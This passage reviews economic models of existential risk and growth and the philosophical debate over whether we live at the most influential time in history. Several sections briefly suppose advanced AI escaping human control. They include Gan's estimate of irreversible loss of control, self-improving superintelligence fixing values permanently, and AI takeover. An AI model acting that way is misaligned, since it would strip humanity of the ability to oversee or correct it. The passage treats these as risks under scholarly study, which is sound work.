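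In this version, faster progress can't reduce the chance of long-run survival. If the risk will already fall fast enough for survival to be possible, faster progress gets people through the danger sooner. If it won't, extinction is certain at the present speed, so going faster can't make it more likely, and a permanent increase in speed might make survival possible. The argument requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policies improve at their own pace and only dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. That situation is close to what people mean by a technological adolescence, so the basic result doesn't address their worry.

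The model therefore includes a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. Humanity then has a chance of lasting survival if two conditions hold. First, when technology improves, people must end up safer than before if they keep their old standard of living and spend all of the gain on safety. In the worked example, doubling technology doubles the risk if people spend everything on consumption, but halves it if they keep consumption unchanged. Second, each doubling of income must add less to wellbeing than the one before, so that people eventually prefer more safety to more consumption.

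The danger can pass even if the planner doesn't care much about future generations, because people who are rich enough will pay a lot to protect themselves. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, the risk is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall about 25 years from now. This gives humanity about a 65% chance of never destroying itself, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that by only 0.7 percentage points. The 65% is not a forecast, because they chose some of the numbers for clarity.

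In this example, the danger passes very slowly. Their formula makes the risk fall by 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Thorstad's five-century case needs a much faster fall. But his model assumes that risk stops falling after the dangerous period, so extinction always comes eventually. In their model, risk keeps falling forever, so humanity can survive a long dangerous period.

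Their result also depends on technology continuing to improve exponentially. If it improved by a constant amount each year, as Philippon found for productivity, the risk in their example would fall too slowly, and a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. Anyone who uses this model to argue that the present danger will pass is therefore also forecasting growth over many centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new model answers Thorstad's criticism. It answers his complaint about consumption, but the planner still chooses for everyone. In reality, a country that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost, while the rest of the world gets most of the benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling in this way. Greater wealth also makes it easier to fund an arms race, as well as safety. A commenter in *Existential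 Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, made the related point that countries might spend money on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they become.

Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), thinks models in which this happens seem consistent with the data. But most of the safety we see people buy protects them from ordinary dangers, such as accidents and disease. A driver who pays for a safer car gets the benefit personally, so such purchases are weak evidence that countries will pay to prevent human extinction.

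### When new inventions are the danger

Getting through a dangerous stage quickly helps only if the danger comes from having a technology. The danger might instead come from developing one, as Charles Jones assumed in a 2016 model where each new technology has some chance of killing everyone. He compared this to Russian roulette. Playing ten rounds over a hundred years is as dangerous as playing them over ten years, but stopping after five rounds would be safer.

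If both existing and new technologies are dangerous, the safest speed of progress is somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible. Faster progress shortens the time in which existing technologies could cause a catastrophe, but may leave people less time to prepare for each new technology. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". Zero growth would be safest only if existing technologies were harmless, and nuclear weapons are already dangerous.

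Slowing down is more useful if people spend the extra time on safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company developing AI, from systems that can fully automate software engineering to systems that outperform top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. In one of Gan's plans, the company first uses all its computing power for safety research. It then develops AI along the original path, while using its remaining computing power to continue the safety work. The final system arrives at most a year later, and the risk falls to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in Gan's central case.

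Both percentages depend on estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the research achieved nothing, the delay would only give existing systems more time to cause harm. Gan reaches a different conclusion about speed than Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, partly because they mostly study the speed of technology as a whole, whereas Gan considers a company that can speed up safety research and slow down everything else.

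### How much danger growth is worth

The fastest safe rate of progress may still be slower than people want. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how much existential risk would be worth accepting for the growth AI could bring. The answer depends heavily on how much extra wealth improves people's lives.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at four times their annual consumption, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for the present. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction they should accept for a permanent increase in consumption if they aim to maximise expected wellbeing.

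| Increase in consumption | Each doubling improves life equally | Each doubling improves life half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 15% | 11% |
| 10-fold | 37% | 18% |
| 1,000-fold | 63% | 20% |

In the last column, even unlimited wealth couldn't justify a risk above 20%, because people's lives would already be four-fifths as good as money could make them. Most of us would find all of these figures shockingly high. They depend on the assumptions that growth would never come without the gamble, and that people care about extinction only because of its effect on total wellbeing.

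If people could have the same growth later at a lower risk, the acceptable risk would be much smaller. Suppose a ten-year delay cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. People would consume less for ten years, but humanity would have a slightly better chance of surviving to enjoy every later century. For someone who cares equally about all generations, the delay is well worth it if the danger will then pass. If the danger will continue at 20% a century, the extra percentage point of survival adds, on average, only about five years of civilisation at its future standard of living, and the delay may not be worth it.

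## Whether it is credible that we live at the most influential time

People who want to spend money on humanity's long-run future must also choose between acting now and waiting. MacAskill thinks they have a good reason to wait. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of a few centuries wastes very little of the future. A fund whose return exceeds economic growth by one percentage point would increase its share of the world economy sevenfold in 200 years. Waiting would be a mistake, though, if we have opportunities now that nobody will have later.

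MacAskill therefore examines the claim that an astronomical number of people will live and that we are "among the very most influential" of them, perhaps among the top million. He defines a person's influence as the expected good they can do by spending resources directly. This claim is stronger than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries. MacAskill chose it because a donor should wait for the best time to spend, whether it is one century away or ten. He concludes that the claim is quite unlikely to be true.

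### Two views that imply the claim

The time of perils hypothesis is one reason to think we might live at the most influential time. MacAskill points out that donors have a reason to hurry only if the danger is both unusually high and unusually easy to reduce.

The other view is that we are approaching lock-in. MacAskill associates it with Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On their account, an AI that can improve itself might become more intelligent than all of humanity combined within days or weeks. Its goals, or those of whoever controlled it, would then determine what happens everywhere in the universe that we can reach. Karnofsky (2021), in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, similarly argues that advanced AI could lead to a civilisation whose values stay fixed for billions of years.

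No human ruler has come close to fixing values permanently, partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. Software doesn't age, and it can copy itself exactly. If values became fixed in 2080, nobody in the year 3000 could change them, so nearly all influence over the long-run future would belong to people who lived before 2080. Lock-in therefore supports MacAskill's claim more directly than a dangerous century does, since people who survived the danger might still have many important choices to make.

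### The base-rate argument

MacAskill's first objection relies on the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should treat yourself as a random member of your population before considering any specific evidence. For example, your prior probability of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million.

He applies this to everyone who will ever live. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and has a billion people in each century, ten thousand trillion people are to come. If humanity also settles one in a thousand of the galaxy's stars, the number is a trillion trillion. Even if the total is only a hundred trillion, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million, similar to the chance of winning a lottery.

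Evidence can raise a low prior. The Bayes factor measures its strength, as how many times more likely we would be to see the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false. Going from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires a factor of about ten million. According to MacAskill, a randomised trial that only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and 100 counts as decisive. Reaching ten million would take about fifteen such trials, all independent and with the same result. The arguments for a time of perils or for lock-in are informal and mostly about events that haven't happened, so he doubts that they could be anywhere near strong enough.

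But people often have enough evidence to overcome a tiny prior. Perhaps 100 billion people have ever lived, so the prior probability of being the first to walk on the Moon is about 1 in 100 billion, yet Neil Armstrong could be sure he was. MacAskill makes the same point with a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but someone who deals the cards face up has no reason to doubt the order they see.

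He thinks our case is different because it is "fishy". If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit, we should suspect that nobody shuffled them, even if we were almost certain beforehand that somebody had. Similarly, if an argument leads us to think we live at the most important time ever, the argument is more likely to contain a mistake than its conclusion is to be true. People notice the events around them more easily than those of the distant past or future, and those who want the world to take extinction more seriously may be too ready to believe that the danger is high.

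### Li Si and other false alarms

MacAskill's example of this bias is Li Si, a philosopher who advised the ruler of Qin in the third century BCE. Li Si urged the ruler to conquer the rival Chinese states immediately, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin did unify China, so Li Si was right that the opportunity was great. But the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, and few people would now call that moment the most important in human history. Li Si also had a reason to exaggerate, because he was trying to persuade a king to act.

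In the earlier post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimated how common such false alarms are. He supposed that people in at least one of the last hundred centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the crucial time. He thought this was conservative, given the founding of the great religions, the industrial revolution and the world wars. If so, such evidence has a Bayes factor of at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

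One commenter replied that people have also mistaken pivotal times for ordinary ones. The Roman poet Lucretius saw that the arts were still improving and explained this by saying the world was young, and Isaac Newton apparently explained the inventions of his day in a similar way. Neither thought he lived at a special time, though Newton lived shortly before the industrial revolution. MacAskill answered that overlooked turning points don't make it probable that we are at one now. He is right, but they show that it isn't always safe to assume our time is ordinary.

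The one-in-a-hundred rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Using a single rate also means treating all such beliefs as equally well founded. Li Si had no evidence that a mistake could end the human species, whereas people since 1945 have had weapons that could destroy civilisation. If good evidence of that kind is rarer than the feeling of living at a turning point, the Bayes factor could be well above 100.

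### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord agreed, in a comment on the same post, that if MacAskill's prior were right, the evidence probably couldn't overcome it, but he rejected the prior. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, and an early one prevents a later one. If such an event had a 10% chance of happening in each century until it happened, it would have a 65% chance of happening in the first ten centuries, but only a 23% chance of happening in the next ten. A prior that spreads the probability evenly over all of history leaves out this decline.

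Ord suggested using Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first pivotal event this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure history in lives rather than years. By his rough count, this century will contain a twentieth as many lives as all of history so far, which gives a chance of about 1 in 20. A slightly different rule, which he thought more realistic, gives about 1 in 40.

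The choice of prior greatly changes how much evidence we need.

| Prior | Prior probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A million people out of a hundred trillion | 1 in 100 million | about 10 million |
| One century out of 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,000 | about 200 |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | about 2 |

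MacAskill objected that Ord's rule gives strange answers to similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to think she had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 75%, although one of them must be. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for qualities like strength. He meant it for events that rule out later ones, and a century that contains such an event has a good chance of being the most influential.

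MacAskill's other objection, that the answer depends on when we start counting, is more damaging. If we count in years from the origin of our species, Laplace's rule gives a 0.05% chance of a first pivotal event in the next hundred years. If we count from the first atomic bomb, it gives 55%. Ord also admitted that his rule would have led us to expect such an event already. If we count in centuries, it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without one. MacAskill argued that so many centuries without a pivotal event should make us favour priors on which such events are very rare.

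For most of those centuries, however, nobody had the technology to destroy humanity or to fix its values permanently, so we can infer little from the lack of such an event about what happens once people do. Ord's weaker claim, that early times deserve more weight than an even spread gives them, is convincing, and MacAskill largely accepts it. The figure of 1 in 20 is much less convincing. Reasonable people can choose priors that differ by a factor of millions, so neither side can settle the question without evidence about particular dangers and technologies.

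Ord also argued that MacAskill's prior would make us almost certain that humanity won't go extinct this century, whatever we learn about engineered viruses. Extinction would make this a decisive time, and the prior makes that very unlikely. It would be odd to get so much reassurance from a guess about how many people will live in the distant future.

### Being early and being influential

Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argues that our position is surprising because we are so early. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a random person is among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. Yet anyone who expects a vast future has to believe that we are among them. About a tenth of those early people are alive today, so living in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising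 as being this early.

There are also ordinary reasons to expect early people to be influential. A small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than one spread across a galaxy. A civilisation may develop dangerous technologies before it can protect itself from them. Someone who knew only that humanity began on one planet and later filled the galaxy would probably guess that the beginning was risky.

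Shlegeris sees three other possibilities for anyone who finds it too hard to believe that we are early in human history. Humanity may not have a long future, we may be living in a computer simulation, or we may be badly confused. MacAskill's 2019 post also discussed simulations, because our descendants might simulate the most important periods more often than others. He preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for our importance are weak.

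Shlegeris makes the stronger argument. MacAskill himself says that our living so early is a reason to move far from the prior. However, "early" could include everyone who lives before humanity spreads to other stars, which may take thousands of years. Being early therefore doesn't show that our century is more important than the next twenty.

### How this differs from the doomsday argument

The doomsday argument also starts from our place among all the people who will ever live, but its conclusion is about how many there will be. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 100 trillion, and the two seem equally likely at first. If it's 200 billion, a random person has a 1 in 2 chance of being among the first 100 billion, as we are. If it's 100 trillion, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Being early therefore makes the smaller total 500 times as likely as the larger one, so by this reasoning we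 should expect humanity to end relatively soon.

Many philosophers avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion by adopting the self-indication assumption, under which your own existence is evidence for larger populations. A world with 500 times as many people gets 500 times as much weight, which exactly cancels the argument's shift toward smaller populations.

MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, but it doesn't undermine his argument, because he takes the vast future as given and asks how likely we are to be among the most influential people. Knowing that 100 trillion people will live doesn't make any particular person more likely to be among the million most influential.

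The two arguments can still be combined. Seeming to be extremely influential would be less of a coincidence in a small population than in a large one. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen explored the combined argument in an earlier paper, *Doomsday Rings Twice*, and found that we could resist it by becoming less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all.

### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen objects that MacAskill's claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was special partly because humanity might not survive it. In MacAskill's version, an astronomical number of people will live, so if we knew it was true, we would know that humanity survives and would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction.

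Mogensen suggests saying instead that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of extinction and greatly raises the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion will follow. Even though the expected population is enormous, if we are the last, a random person alive today has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. The overall prior is therefore at least 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's lowest figure of one in a million trillion.

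The mathematics is correct, but nearly all of that 1 in 77,000 comes from cases where humanity dies out. People who want to prevent extinction hope to bring about the other case, where their success leads to a vast future. MacAskill can restate his target as the conditional claim that if humanity survives, we will have been among the most influential people ever. He thinks Parfit would have endorsed this claim, and Mogensen's calculation doesn't raise its prior. The calculation does show that a low prior for MacAskill's claim isn't a reason to think extinction is unlikely.

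### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't rely on priors, is that influence has increased over time, mainly because people have learned more, and will probably keep increasing. In 1600, educated Europeans believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They also regarded slavery as natural and approved of torturing heretics. We would be glad if such people had invested their money for us to spend instead of spending it themselves.

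The contrast with 1970 is smaller, but scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. We still know little about how well civilisation could recover from a disaster, or how to compare a tiny chance of an enormous benefit with the certainty of a small one. If our successors come to understand these things, they should be able to spend the money better than we can.

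In a comment on the 2019 post, Carl Shulman doubted that people in the past were so ignorant. The founders of computer science had discussed dangerous AI, and scientists in the early 20th century had worried about engineered plagues. MacAskill accepted that his original claim about this was too strong and probably wrong. Shulman thought one extra person who cared about the long-run future might have achieved much more in 1960 than today, because hardly anyone was working on these problems then, and starting a new field usually does more good than making an existing one 1% bigger.

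Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. Both work by changing what later people want. Even if direct spending becomes more effective over time, investment may improve just as quickly. If £1,000 could do one unit of good by either route in 1900 and two units by either route in 2000, the upward trend would be no reason to prefer investment.

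Knowledge is growing, but we would see the same rising trend if influence were about to peak. If lock-in happened in 2060, influence might grow every year until then and fall almost to nothing afterwards. Shlegeris agrees that the year someone builds the first superintelligence will probably matter more than 2020. He takes this as a reason to build up skills for the coming decades, which is very different from leaving money to people a thousand years from now.

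### The times a donor can choose between

Greg Lewis pointed out that donors only need to compare the present with times they can pass resources to, not with all of history. They can't send money to the past, and they probably can't send it a million years into the future.

MacAskill accepts this and considers a claim restricted to the next thousand years. He still thinks we are unlikely to be the people in that period who can do the most good. If 100 billion people live in the next thousand years, the prior probability of being among the million who can do the most good is 1 in 100,000. But a donor deciding when to spend has only ten centuries to choose from. Each has a prior probability of 1 in 10 of being the best, so it would take only moderate evidence to favour this one.

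MacAskill also replies that the restricted claim isn't enough for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose account of superintelligence implies that we live near the most important time ever. That's true, but a donor can support work on AI without accepting their whole account.

Even if we knew that this was the most influential century, we would still need to work out whether to give now or invest the money and give later. At a 5% return, a fund grows about 131-fold in a hundred years. If the fund were certain to survive, giving now would do more good only if each pound could achieve over 131 times as much now as it could then. If there were a 2% chance each year of losing the whole fund to war, theft or a change of purpose, the threshold would fall to about 17.

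Shlegeris points out a problem for people who use the base-rate argument to recommend patience. If money can grow exponentially for centuries, anyone alive early enough to invest has a far better opportunity than almost everyone who will ever live. A prior that makes it hard to believe that we are special should also make it hard to believe that we have this opportunity. MacAskill avoids a formal contradiction by leaving investment out of his definition of influence, but that doesn't make the opportunity less surprising.

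### How unusual the present is

Our time is unusual in some ways that don't depend on forecasts about AI or estimates of existential risk. All of humanity lives on one planet, so one person can reach almost anyone else immediately. A message to the nearest star would take four years to arrive, and one across the galaxy would take about 100,000. If humanity ever fills the galaxy, today's population will also be tiny by comparison, and each of us will have controlled an unusually large share of humanity's resources.

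Shulman added that early chances to affect the future matter more because later ones may never come. If extinction or lock-in had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, it would have about a 50% chance of happening within 700 years and be almost certain within a million. MacAskill called Shulman's points about population and lock-in powerful and said he should have included them in his own post. But he replied that a small population doesn't help people who have no opportunities or don't know how to use them.

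The present growth rate is also unusual, because growth near this rate can't continue for more than a small part of a long future. MacAskill thinks this is the strongest argument for our importance. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are most likely to discover those technologies while progress is fast. He reasons that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within our 10,000 years.

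Karnofsky (2021) makes a broader version of this argument in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*. He thinks people could develop technology this century that would let them spread rapidly through the galaxy. He doubted such arguments for years because they made our time seem suspiciously special, but he now thinks the alternatives are strange too. In *Most important century*, he points out that even if expansion begins 100,000 years from now, we still live in the tiny part of the galaxy's history when it goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. The summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, adds that living in a simulation would be almost as weird.

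This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a vast future merely because it would make us special. It's less effective against someone who thinks humanity will die out before leaving the solar system. They can see us as fairly typical members of a species that never became very important, which isn't a wild view. But if humanity stays on Earth and survives for as long as the planet is habitable, at a billion people per century, we would still be among the first 1 in 100,000 people ever to live.

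None of these features is unique to the present century. People in 2300 may also live on one planet, and MacAskill thinks humanity could remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even a civilisation spread across the solar system could communicate within hours. The table shows the probability that each century is the most influential, assuming that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth and that every century in that period is equally likely.

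| Chance that the most influential time is in the period | Period lasts 500 years | Period lasts 3,000 years | Period lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

This is why MacAskill can accept that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years and still doubt that we are among them. To favour this century over nearby ones, we need evidence that something decisive will probably happen soon. Paul Christiano argued, again in the comments, that centuries shouldn't all count equally. Growth has sped up about tenfold several times before, and if it did so again, a hundred years could bring more growth than all of history so far. He put the chance of another such change within the next century at well over 10%. On his view, the case for this century depends on how soon growth will accelerate, which today depends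 mostly on how soon AI can do research.

### How MacAskill's view has changed

In a 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up". *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* criticizes his 2020 paper for not really giving numbers for his prior or final view. He thought it plausible that even a 0.1% chance would justify spending significant resources on the dangers of this century, because so much would be at stake.

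His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* emphasises the importance of the present much more. He compares civilisation to molten glass, which people can shape while it's hot but not after it sets, and suggests that advanced AI could make it set. He writes that few people who ever live will have as much power as we do to improve the future. This is close to the claim he had argued against, although "few" is much vaguer than a million out of a hundred trillion.

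He went further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025), estimating that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so a fall means events have settled part of what was open. For example, if there were a one in three chance that this century would settle everything, and otherwise nothing, the expected variance would fall by a third.

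If that estimate is right, at most two later centuries can be expected to settle as much as this one. If the total were spread evenly over a million centuries, each would settle only a millionth of it. MacAskill has therefore come to believe that this century is extraordinarily pivotal, a conclusion that would have looked fishy under his earlier argument.

Most of the expected fall comes from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. In a forum summary of the paper, he lists developments that could have extremely persistent effects, including institutions enforced by AI, one group gaining power over the whole world, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that steering them in better directions would be very valuable.

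MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. For instance, a world government that was secure for twenty years might use that time to develop surveillance that kept it secure for two hundred, and then use those two centuries to make itself permanent. If this is possible, the decisive moment could come well before anyone knows how to preserve a regime's values for a billion years.

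His estimate of a one-third fall is about how pivotal the century is, whereas his earlier paper was about how much good a donor can do. Someone who accepts the new estimate might therefore still save her money until 2040, when she expects to understand AI better, but would have little reason to save it until 2400.
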